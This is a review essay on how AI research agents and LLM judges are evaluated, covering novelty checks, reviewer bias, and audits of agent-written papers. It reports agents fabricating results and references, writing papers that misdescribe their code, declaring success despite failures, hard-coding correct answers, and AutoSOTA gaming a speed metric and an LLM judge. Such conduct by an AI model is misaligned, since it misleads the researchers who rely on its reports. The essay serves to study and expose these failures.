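People who expect plagiarism will find more of it, and in four cases the earlier authors lowered the score by two points or more. Those authors may also be quick to see their own work in other people's. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources. More seriously, the study included no human proposals. Some ideas that researchers write in ten days would probably also match earlier papers, so the 24 per cent figure isn't evidence that language models copy more than people do. The study does show that reviewers can give high novelty scores even when there is a good deal of copying.

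### How a reworded method passes a novelty check

The agent from the 2024 study had its own check for copies, and similar systems use much the same procedure:

1. *Search.* A language model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and uses the results to write better queries. It stops after ten rounds or 100 papers.
2. *Compare.* The model scores the papers for relevance, keeps the top ten, and compares the proposal with each of them separately.
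3. *Decide.* If any of the ten is substantially the same as the proposal, the system discards the proposal.

This check removed only about 1 per cent of proposals. Every document that the experts scored 5 had passed a check of this kind.

One of them was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an example from the 2024 study. Its method matches that of *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun on estimating how sure a language model is of its answer. They ask the model the same question several times, measure how similar each pair of answers is, and store the similarities in a table called a weighted adjacency matrix. They then calculate the model's uncertainty from the table. If the answers differ widely, the model is unsure. The AI proposal calls the table a "resonance graph". Lin and colleagues confirmed that the methods match.

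A search for "semantic resonance" is unlikely to find a paper that never mentions resonance. If that paper isn't among the ten the model reads, the comparison can't find the match, and the system correctly reports that the proposal differs from everything it retrieved. The reviewers in the 2024 study did not notice the match either.

The check could also have failed at the comparison, but another experiment suggests that searching is the bigger problem. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers and tested whether language models could identify them as copies. Given the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised 89 per cent of the copies. When they had to search for the original, Claude identified 51 per cent and GPT-4o 69 per cent. If the models recognised copies at the same rate once they had found the original, Claude's searches found about 58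 per cent of the originals (51.3/88.8) and GPT-4o's about 77 per cent. On a set of 36 copies, the plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar detected none.

These copies should have been easy to catch because each came from a single paper, although the experiment allowed only five rounds of searching instead of ten. A proposal that combines three papers could pass even if the search finds all three, because the model compares it with one paper at a time. The test also included only copies, so it could not measure false alarms, and a detector that labelled every proposal a copy would have scored 100 per cent.

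### Whether language models can judge novelty

A judge that knows the field well might do better if searching is the weak point. But *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews by language models focus mainly on technical validity and less on novelty than experts' reviews do. Zhong and colleagues, who created IdeaTaste, cite three more studies from 2026, one on novelty and two on general quality and soundness, as evidence that LLM judges of research ideas are not yet reliable.

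Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested judgements of research questions, which are easier to assess than whole proposals. They used language models to reconstruct 1,434 questions that 746 computer science papers had addressed. Six models then read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Most of these differed from the paper's question but were on the same broad topic. The researchers rightly say that this doesn't show whether the models' questions were good or bad, because it compares them with only one paper.

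Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in earlier work. When shown the authors' question together with five from GPT-5.5, Gemini rated at least one of the five as less obvious than the authors' in 79 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek did so in 53 per cent.

These win rates are poor evidence that the judges prefer machine-written questions, because the model had five attempts and the authors had one. If a judge ranked six equally good questions at random, without ties, at least one of the model's five would beat the authors' question five times in six, or 83 per cent of the time.

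The comparison by experts is more informative. In 50 cases, two experts each compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which.

| Which question was less obvious? | Authors' question | GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 39 | 7 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 28 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 41 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 26 | 15 |

Both experts preferred the authors' questions, but both LLM judges preferred the model's. The experts agreed with each other in 60 per cent of cases, and with the LLM judges in 22 to 40 per cent.

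The two experts agreed 60 per cent of the time. Both chose the authors' question more often than not, so they would have agreed about 49 per cent of the time even if their individual verdicts were unrelated. That gives a kappa of about 0.2, similar to that of the experts in AInstein. Agreement between each expert and each LLM judge was within about four percentage points of chance. The LLM judges' verdicts were therefore almost useless for predicting an expert's, but one expert's verdict also predicted the other's only weakly.

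The experts' main complaint was that the model's questions were narrow. For example, "does cold rye flour from the same mill also make flatter bread?" stays very close to the baker's page. It may well be new to the field, because nobody has bothered to ask it, but it isn't much of an advance. Novelty is a limited standard because a small variation on a known question can be completely new.

When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges directly whether a question stayed too close to one source, the judges also favoured the authors' questions, in 82 and 90 per cent of the 50 cases. They did so even though the model could again put forward its best of five questions, so this finding is stronger than the win rates for novelty. The judges could recognise narrowness but evidently didn't count it against novelty.

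The researchers then removed some constraints from the instructions for writing questions. Gemini rated its own new questions as broad as the authors', but the originality score it gave them fell from 2.4 to 1.9 out of 3. The experts still preferred the authors' questions, which set a high standard because they came from the most-cited tenth of papers.

A simple measure of similarity would not have solved the problem. Software rated the authors' questions as closer in meaning to the earlier papers than the models' questions were. A judge that rewarded distance from the retrieved papers would therefore have preferred the models' questions, which the experts found more obvious.

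### Judging quality and soundness

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. A Claude model wrote all the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, the researchers agreed on 53 per cent of comparisons, which is close to chance. Afterwards, they agreed on 68 per cent of comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence.

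Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs where a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the other models' results were within the range expected from guessing. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, which is too large to rank the models reliably, but the results do show that the best model falls short of researchers on choices that people find fairly clear.

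Part of that gap arises because the models often judged proposals by how well they answered their questions, though both the models and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues don't give its score on the other 18 pairs, but if the two published figures come from the same setup, it was about 23 per cent. That is far worse than guessing and suggests that the model was consistently using the wrong criterion, which may be easier to fix than a general lack of judgement.

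A commenter on the forum LessWrong objects that the researchers in *TASTE* had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used little computation and couldn't search the web. The published schedule supports the ten-minute estimate. The results therefore reflect quick impressions, and neither side had much chance to check whether an idea was new.

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot an experiment that wouldn't properly test its hypothesis. They took 1,099 machine-learning papers submitted to ICLR, removed the results, and used the reviewers' scores to label the remaining proposals sound or unsound. On average, 12 models approved 92 per cent of the sound proposals but also 74 per cent of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved 20 per cent of the unsound proposals but only 36 per cent of the sound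 ones. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model under the normal instructions, rejected every proposal under the stricter ones.

The stricter instructions made the models judge more harshly but not more accurately. Their balanced accuracy was 59 per cent before the change and 58 per cent after.

The ICLR reviewers had read the full papers, so results that the models couldn't see may have influenced the labels. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 researchers label 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. Under the normal instructions, the models still approved 65 per cent of the proposals that these researchers labelled unsound. The models can recognise obvious flaws, however. When the team took 100 sound proposals and gave them experiments that clearly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 to 1 per cent. The models struggle with subtler flaws, and access to the literature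 did not solve this. A system that searches for related papers before judging still approved 66 per cent of the unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

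## Complete papers written by agents, and what audits of them find

The models in SoundnessBench judged plans with the results removed. When an agent also runs its experiments and writes them up, testers can compare its method with a published one on the same data. But the agent can then also report numbers that its code never produced, or describe a method that it didn't run, and someone who reads only the paper may not notice.

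### Withholding the published method

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built the five research tasks in *ResearchGym* from papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They started with 1,387 papers, used a language model to help remove those that lacked public code and data or needed heavy computing, and chose five of the remaining 90 by hand.

For each paper, the team took the public code and deleted the new method. This left the data, the scoring scripts, and the *baselines*, the earlier methods that the new method was meant to beat. The agent receives these files, a description of the goal, and a results table with blanks for its own method. Its score can then be compared with those of the strongest baseline and the published method. To check that each task still worked, the team put the deleted method back and got close to the published scores. They also looked for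 hints left in the files, limited web searches to material from before October 2024, and blocked 160 web addresses related to the papers.

An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 attempts. On average, it produced valid results for only about a quarter of the sub-tasks, which mostly repeat the same problem on different data.

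The one success was on a task about explaining predictions from time-series data. The reported improvement of 11.5 per cent is an average over two versions of the task's main measure. The agent's method scored 31 per cent above the baseline on one and 8 per cent below it on the other, whereas the published method had beaten the baseline on both.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also express scores as a share of the published score, which can make an agent look better than it is. In one task, on continual learning, a network must learn new categories without forgetting old ones. The agent's best attempt reached 80.4 per cent accuracy. That is 91 per cent of the published method's 88.0 per cent, but it is lower than the 86.8 per cent scored by one of the baselines in the files the agent was given.

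The team then told the agent the core idea of the published method, to test whether it lacked ideas or the ability to carry them out. It still didn't beat the baseline on any task. In one case, it understood the idea but didn't notice that the component meant to generate training data never produced any. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution is the bigger problem. Ideas seem to matter too, since the agent with the hint beat its own earlier average on three of the five tasks.

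Without the hint, its ideas were very similar to one another. In more than 20 attempts at continual learning, every method added a small set of trainable weights and penalised changes to whatever had mattered for earlier categories, though each had a new name.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and other agents have done better on other tasks. In *AIRA₂*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues report that a Meta agent beat the best human result on 6 of 20 research tasks.

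### Starting from the published paper

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), from Google, reports the highest success rate, with its system improving on the published result for 86 of 107 machine-learning papers. The system receives the published paper and its code and has to do better, whereas ResearchGym withholds the method. This is an easier starting point, because the paper supplies a working method, suitable data and a set of baselines, but a lot of ordinary research also begins this way.

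ScientistTwo is a team of agents, built on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, that works through these steps:

1. *Find weaknesses.* One agent lists the limitations of the published method, and another checks whether the list is complete enough.
2. *Propose ideas.* The system writes ideas for fixing the limitations and ranks them by novelty, using two papers found by web search as references.
3. *Test them.* It tries an idea on part of the data, then on all of it, and can adjust a promising idea that falls short.
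4. *Improve them.* It uses the results to write better ideas. It tests two ideas per round for up to four rounds, and stops early if four ideas succeed.
5. *Take the best one apart.* It removes components one at a time to see which are responsible for the gain. Researchers call this an *ablation study*.
6. *Write and revise.* It drafts a paper, gets a review from an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer, and runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms. A further agent can send the method itself back for more work.

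This takes about two and a half days per paper and costs 3,765 dollars on average.

In one case, the published method forecasts quantities such as electricity use by looking up similar stretches of past data. ScientistTwo's version splits those stretches into slow trends and fast fluctuations, learns how much weight to give each, and ignores them when they don't help. Across seven datasets, it reduced the average squared error by 2.5 per cent and the average absolute error by 0.2 per cent. On the electricity data, the published method was slightly more accurate.

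### What beating a published result implies

Nam and colleagues report an average improvement of 25.2 per cent, counting only the 86 successes. A few very large gains pull this average well above the median of 7.7 per cent. The average also mixes different kinds of measure. Cutting an error rate from 2 to 1 per cent is a 50 per cent improvement, but the same change expressed as accuracy, from 98 to 99 per cent, is an improvement of about 1 per cent.

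Picking the best of several attempts can also make an improvement look larger than it is. If the baker tries eight new recipes that are no better than her old one, bakes one loaf of each and keeps the tallest, each loaf has an even chance of beating her usual height. At least one will beat it 99.6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁸), and on average the tallest will beat it by about 1.4 times the standard deviation of her loaves' heights. ScientistTwo tests up to eight ideas, picks the winner by its results on the full benchmark, and reports those same results in its paper. It looks for improvement across several datasets and measures, which makes a lucky winner less likely, and a typical gain of 7.7 per cent is probably more than luck on many of these problems. Testing the winning methods on new data would show how much of each gain is real.

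Even a real gain may not come from a good idea. Nam and colleagues compare ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, an earlier system that edits published code to improve a single number. On one paper, AutoSOTA made a method faster by cutting its rounds of calculation from 50 to 10. Those rounds kept the answers within required limits, but the target number measured only speed. On another paper, AutoSOTA raised the score by changing how text was shown to an LLM judge, without changing the method. When it repeated the evaluation, the score was below the original. Nam and colleagues have an interest in their own system comparing well, but their examples are specific enough for others to check.

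ScientistTwo's ablation studies guard against some of this. One of its designs beat the published method on five of six measures, but the system did not count it as a success because the ablation study showed that the gain came from general training techniques rather than the new design. This makes the 86 successes more meaningful than a simple count of higher scores.

Beating a published number doesn't show that a method is new, either. An agent described in *Infinity Machine* (2026) searched for an open mathematical problem where it could improve on the best known result and found a code that appeared to beat a record of 215, but its audit found that the code was already public. Gupta and Pruthi found novelty checks that used ten papers to be unreliable, and ScientistTwo's check uses only two, so some of its 86 methods may well exist under other names. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that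 the system mostly makes local refinements and does not yet produce fundamentally new theory.

### AI reviewers and their biases

An *AI reviewer* is an LLM judge that lists a manuscript's strengths and weaknesses and usually scores it. Nam and colleagues used two, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and ScholarPeer. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer is a public service that scores papers on ICLR's scale. ScholarPeer is the reviewer that ScientistTwo uses while revising, and two of its developers also developed ScientistTwo. The table compares the average scores, out of 10, of the published papers and the papers that ScientistTwo produced from them.

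| Source of the problems | Stanford: published | Stanford: ScientistTwo | ScholarPeer: published | ScholarPeer: ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 (5 papers) | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| NeurIPS 2025 (38 papers) | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| ICML 2026 spotlights (64 papers) | 6.1 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.6 |

ScholarPeer ranked ScientistTwo's papers higher in every group, but ScientistTwo had revised them to do better in ScholarPeer's reviews. The Stanford scores are better evidence. They put ScientistTwo's papers slightly ahead of the ICLR and NeurIPS papers and clearly behind the ICML spotlights, which were the starting point for 49 of the 86 papers.

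How much revision appeared to improve the ICML papers depended on the reviewer. After the first round, ScholarPeer's acceptance rate rose from 47 to 80 per cent, and the Stanford reviewer's rose from 49 to 73 per cent. After the second round, ScholarPeer's rate rose to 94 per cent, but the Stanford reviewer's fell to 69 per cent, a drop of only two papers. Still, the second round evidently did more to raise ScholarPeer's acceptance rate than to improve the papers, much as training against a rubric eventually raised scores without improving plans.

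Nine human reviewers also compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with human-written ones and rated the two groups about equal overall. They rated ScientistTwo's experiments somewhat better and its methods very slightly worse.

Several studies have found that AI reviewers are too generous and miss mistakes. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the models failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. When given the figures, they scored slightly higher and found fewer errors. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counted phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of ICLR papers. These phrases appeared in 94 per cent of reviews by a Llama model and 32 per cent of those by a GPT model, compared with 23 per cent of human reviews.

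*Style over Substance?* (2026) found that changing a paper's wording can alter an AI reviewer's verdict even when the research stays the same. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers score papers written by language models higher than papers written by people. This could greatly affect comparisons between agents' papers and human ones, although the size of the effect probably differs between reviewers.

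This is compatible with King and Worthington's favourable results, because a review can contain useful criticism even if its score is a poor indicator of whether the paper is sound.

### Early attempts at whole papers

Reviewers who see only the manuscript can't tell whether the experiments happened as described. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 201 research tasks based on conference workshops and found that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80 per cent of cases. Those were early agents, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

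*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to turn machine-learning ideas into papers using six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The agents drifted from the plan when the work became difficult, lost track of earlier steps, and declared success despite obvious failures.

The fourth attempt became a paper at Agents4Science 2025. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first conference where AI agents were both the main authors and the main reviewers. Acceptance there was probably easier than at a leading conference. Nam and colleagues ran four papers accepted at Agents4Science through the Stanford reviewer, which gave them an average score of 3.8 and would have accepted none of them.

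### Checking 117 papers against their code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined papers written by ordinary coding agents rather than specially built research systems. Its test, ResearchArena, gives an agent the name of a field, such as computer vision or operating system design, and short guidelines on how to do research. The agent chooses a question, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6), Codex (with GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (with Kimi K2.5) each wrote three papers in each of 13 fields, 117 in total. Each paper cost about $9.

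The Stanford reviewer scored the manuscripts first. For comparison, it also scored 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. The accepted papers averaged 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, so they looked about as good as a typical human submission.

But the Stanford reviewer barely separated the accepted human papers from the rejected ones. Its average scores for the two groups differ by 0.25 points, while those of the conference's own reviewers differ by 1.52. If the scores follow a bell curve, their spread implies that the Stanford reviewer would score a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60 per cent of the time. A Stanford reviewer score close to the human average is therefore weak evidence of quality.

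Zhang and colleagues also read the Stanford reviews and judged whether each amounted to an acceptance. By this measure, the reviewer accepted 76 per cent of the papers ICLR had accepted and 52 per cent of those it had rejected, but 41 per cent of Claude Code's papers, 13 per cent of Codex's and 5 per cent of Kimi Code's.

Next, all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers together checked each paper against the same files for integrity problems, but did not score it. The table gives the average scores out of 10 and the share of papers in which the researchers found each problem.

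| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper doesn't match code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabricated or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments don't follow the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues group these problems into three kinds of failure. *Fabricated results* range from invented numbers and baselines the agent never ran to settings that differ between the paper and the code. *Underpowered experiments* are too small to support a conclusion, for example because they use one small dataset. In a *plan/execution mismatch*, the agent leaves out something it had planned, such as a comparison with a particular method.

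The agents failed in different ways. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, but spent the least time on its papers and often made up what was missing. Codex planned fewer than six and often called its papers pilot studies, which was honest but limited what they could show. All three agents tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when their own papers mentioned newer ones.

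When Codex repeated its work on faster hardware in the eight fields that need graphics processors, its average score with code and logs fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

The lower scores in the second row may partly reflect stricter reviewers. There is no human score to compare them with, because Zhang and colleagues did not have the agents review the code behind the 200 human papers, which surely has faults too. The researchers' own checks are the stronger evidence because they don't depend on the reviewers' strictness.

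Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reaches the standard of a top conference. This is their overall judgement rather than the result of any one measure, since the Stanford reviewer's comments amounted to acceptance for about 23 of the papers. The conclusion is clearly right for papers with invented results, but for limited papers that report their results honestly, it depends more on the researchers' opinion of what a top conference would accept.

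### ScientistTwo's own audit

Nam and colleagues also checked their papers with an automated audit from an earlier Google project. The audit reruns the code to check the reported scores, looks for violations of the task's rules, checks that the references exist, and compares the described method with the code. Google Research's *Science One Framework* reports that up to 21 per cent of references from earlier systems failed this audit.

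ScientistTwo passed completely. All 49 audited papers had reproducible scores and accurate descriptions, none broke the rules, and all 1,814 references were real.

This result depends on repairs the system makes before the audit. ScientistTwo has separate agents that discard solutions that break the rules, correct references and rewrite the method section to match the code. Without these agents, one of 50 papers broke the rules, 19 of 1,840 references were fabricated, and 11 of 50 papers (22 per cent) misdescribed their method. The last figure is not far below the 31 per cent of Claude Code's papers in ResearchArena that didn't match their code or results, though the two studies count slightly different things.

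When a system repairs exactly what an audit checks before publishing a paper, readers get a more accurate paper, but passing the audit is weaker evidence that the paper has no other faults. The audit also can't show whether a method is new. Nor can it show whether the method would work on other data, because rerunning the same code on the same data reproduces a chance result as well as a real one.

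### Why the two studies reach opposite conclusions

Nam and colleagues conclude that their system, ScientistTwo, produces papers fit for leading conferences, while Zhang and colleagues conclude that three leading agents, including Claude Code, produced none. But the Stanford reviewer, which both teams used, gave their agents' papers similar average scores, 5.7 for ScientistTwo and 5.45 for Claude Code.

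| | ResearchArena | ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The name of a field | A published paper and its code |
| Main models | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Cost per paper | About $9 | About $3,765 |
| Papers judged | All 117 | 86 successes from 107 attempts |
| Checks on the code | AI reviewers and two researchers per paper | Automated audit, after repairs |

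The starting point probably matters most. An agent in ResearchArena has to choose a question, find suitable data and pick its own baselines, and many of its failures come from doing this badly. ScientistTwo gets all of these from a paper that expert reviewers have already accepted, which makes it hard to produce an underpowered study or use an outdated baseline.

ScientistTwo also costs about 400 times as much per paper, and it spends most of its time testing ideas and revising. It can abandon a bad idea and try another, and if nothing works, it produces no paper. ResearchArena counts every paper, even when the experiments went badly.

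ResearchArena tested models that were a few months older, which may explain some of the difference. But even with newer models, ScientistTwo misdescribed its method in about a fifth of its papers before the repairs.

To judge their papers, Nam and colleagues relied mainly on reviewers who read the manuscript, and Zhang and colleagues on people who also inspected the files. Neither study applied its checks to the other's papers. If ResearchArena's researchers examined ScientistTwo's papers, they would probably find far fewer invented numbers, but they might object to other things, such as how the system selected its results.

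Nam and colleagues' claim that other systems fall far short is less well supported. They compared ScientistTwo with seven earlier systems, using between 2 and 21 papers from each, and none of those systems averaged more than 4.1 with the Stanford reviewer. In ResearchArena, Claude Code averaged 5.45 without a special research system, at $9 per paper. The reviewer may have changed between the two studies. A fair test of what ScientistTwo's design adds would give Claude Code the same published papers and budget as ScientistTwo.

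The two results are therefore compatible. An agent system can usually find a measurable improvement when it starts from a good paper and has thousands of dollars to spend, but a general-purpose agent that has to design a whole study on a small budget usually can't produce a sound one.

### A community of 936 agents

A much larger study let agents check one another's work. *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted to alphaXiv on 19 November, describes 936 agents run by 35 laboratories. Over 12 weeks, the agents produced 936 studies with code and data. People provided the topics, computers and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Maier (2026) describes the results in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

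The agents were good at checking work when they ran or read the code. In audits, they recalculated the main findings of studies from the saved output and reproduced every claim they tested. One agent, acting as editor of a journal the agents had founded, read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent then checked its own submission, found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent.

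Agents that read only the text did much worse. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Their balanced accuracy was about 53 per cent, barely better than guessing. This measure is a little harsh, because the corrected versions disclosed the weakness and a reviewer might reasonably still object to it. The reviewers' criticisms were worth following up, but only running code showed which were right. When another agent turned 276 of them into programs and ran them on the data, 49 per cent of the major criticisms and 20 per cent of the minor ones overturned the study's main conclusion.

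Agents also misinterpreted correct numbers. In 68 per cent of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed. If the baker tests four loaves and finds no clear difference, cold flour may still matter, because four loaves are too few to tell.

The evidence on novelty is less clear than the Times Higher Education headline *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) suggests. Two Gemini models, not told who had written each paper, compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar human preprints. On a ten-point scale, they rated the agents' work about two points higher for rigour and 0.4 points lower for novelty. However, the models read only the text, and all 21 text-only judges that the same project tested failed a basic check using scrambled text. The agents' overall lead also came entirely from one laboratory,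 which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

The gap was much larger when the researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning with 166 human papers on the same subject from major conferences. Of the human papers, 90 per cent introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' studies. A solution that beat the strongest baseline appeared in 76 per cent of the human papers and 11 per cent of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a setup the agents had built themselves, and offered no solution.

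Selection explains part of this gap. Conferences prefer new methods that work, and only the human papers had passed that filter. The community gave the agents' negative results the same credit as positive ones. A fairer comparison would include human projects that conferences rejected or nobody wrote up. Even so, a difference between 90 and 20 per cent is probably too large for selection alone to explain, and it fits the narrow range of ideas GPT-5 produced for the same subject in ResearchGym.

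## Questions whose answers were not yet published

Most of the tests described so far rebuild or extend published research, which makes contamination possible. Testers can avoid most of it by choosing questions whose answers nobody has published, although a scientist who used a language model to work out an answer may have left traces of it in the records of the company that runs the model.

Suppose the baker has measured her twenty pairs of loaves, but the newsletter hasn't come out yet. If she gives an agent her question now, it can't copy her answer from the newsletter, and she can compare its work with what she found. She could also give it a question she hasn't studied, such as whether rye flour behaves the same way. Then she has no answer to compare with, so she has to decide in advance what a good study would contain.

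Three studies from 2026 used questions whose answers were not yet published, and their results look contradictory. In the first, agents wrote papers on two machine learning questions, and both were clearly rejected. In the second, none of 135 agent-written papers on 15 open directions in computational science met the conditions scientists had set. In the third, however, the best agent got 49 of 50 calculations in theoretical physics right.

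### Shadow evaluations

In a *shadow evaluation*, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors then review the result as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues ran two, using papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, its own computer and access to the open web.

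One question was whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a point in a space of traits, and move that point by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

The other question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that sounds when accuracy has fallen but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The alarm had to work before anyone knows the correct answers for the new data, and it had to use a property specific to this kind of model.

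David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a reject. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject.

Nguyen objected mainly to the paper's central claim, that no signal from inside the model could beat simpler methods. The agent had tried several such signals and found that none did. In Nguyen's experience those signals don't work, so the agent's experimental results were probably right, but Nguyen called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The paper also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions, which Nguyen recognised as an existing method or part of one. On a standard measure of how well it separated harmful changes from harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones.

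Africa found the choices in the personality paper hard to justify. The agent had picked five traits by hand and measured each mainly by counting words from a list. It had also trained the model on text full of such words, so the count could rise without much change in personality. In the paper's own comparison, changing the weights worked no better than an existing technique.

### How one run went wrong

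The TabPFN agent had 120 hours. In the first 14, it considered six approaches and rejected them all after small experiments. It never tried a fundamentally different approach, although more than 100 hours remained. Instead, it argued that no alarm of the required kind could exist, and about 40 hours earlier than it had planned, it committed to a paper reporting this.

The agent then worked hard on that paper. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing folder, it found and fixed the fault. It took its draft through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject". When repeating the experiments on a second model seemed to overturn the finding, it checked the statistics and found a mistake.

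The agent declared the work finished with three and a half hours left, and Kirgis and colleagues gave it another day. After receiving one more weak reject, it submitted the final version with two hours left and 59 per cent of its model credits unspent.

The personality run was similar. The agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods. After five hours it had some basic positive results from the first method, so it settled on that method and dropped the other two.

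Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and describe five kinds of failure:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result needs, and treated small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data as enough.
- They responded unimaginatively to criticism. The AI reviews raised many of the points that Africa and Nguyen later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They failed to backtrack. They reran individual experiments but never abandoned an approach and started again, although they could have launched a fresh copy of the agent with no memory of the failed work.
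- They managed their time and money badly, and both spent less than half of their model credits.
- They drifted from their instructions. Both papers ran over NeurIPS's page limit, which alone would have got them rejected without review.

The first three are related, because an agent that doesn't see how weak its evidence is has no reason to start again. Africa noticed that the personality agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

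### What the agents did well

The agents handled nearly all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of hours of GPU time and fixed every technical fault except a bug in OpenClaw. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their collaborators to predict what would happen. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about error loops expected the agents to get stuck in one. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

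The researchers who wrote the original papers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and found that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early ones, so the agents' starting point was roughly right.

The team also found no experiments that the agents had hidden or misrepresented to make a paper look better. Five times, a subagent (a helper launched by the main agent) invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it.

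### How much two papers can show

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed. The team also chose questions that call for some creativity, while a lot of useful research is more routine.

The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the papers, had their own answers to the same questions, and are co-authors of the evaluation. Any of this could have made them harsher, but none of it applied to the AI reviewers, which made the same central criticisms. One AI reviewer, like Nguyen, objected that failing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing would work. The agreement is stronger evidence for the criticisms than for the scores, because the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft it saw and might have rejected a good paper too.

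Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) disclose in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, that they are known for a particular position in the debate about whether AI will soon automate its own development. The paper specifies that some of the core team think runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. They published the reviews, and the logs where confidentiality allowed, so that others can check their interpretation.

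The harness is a more serious worry. The bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the two papers were about equally poor.

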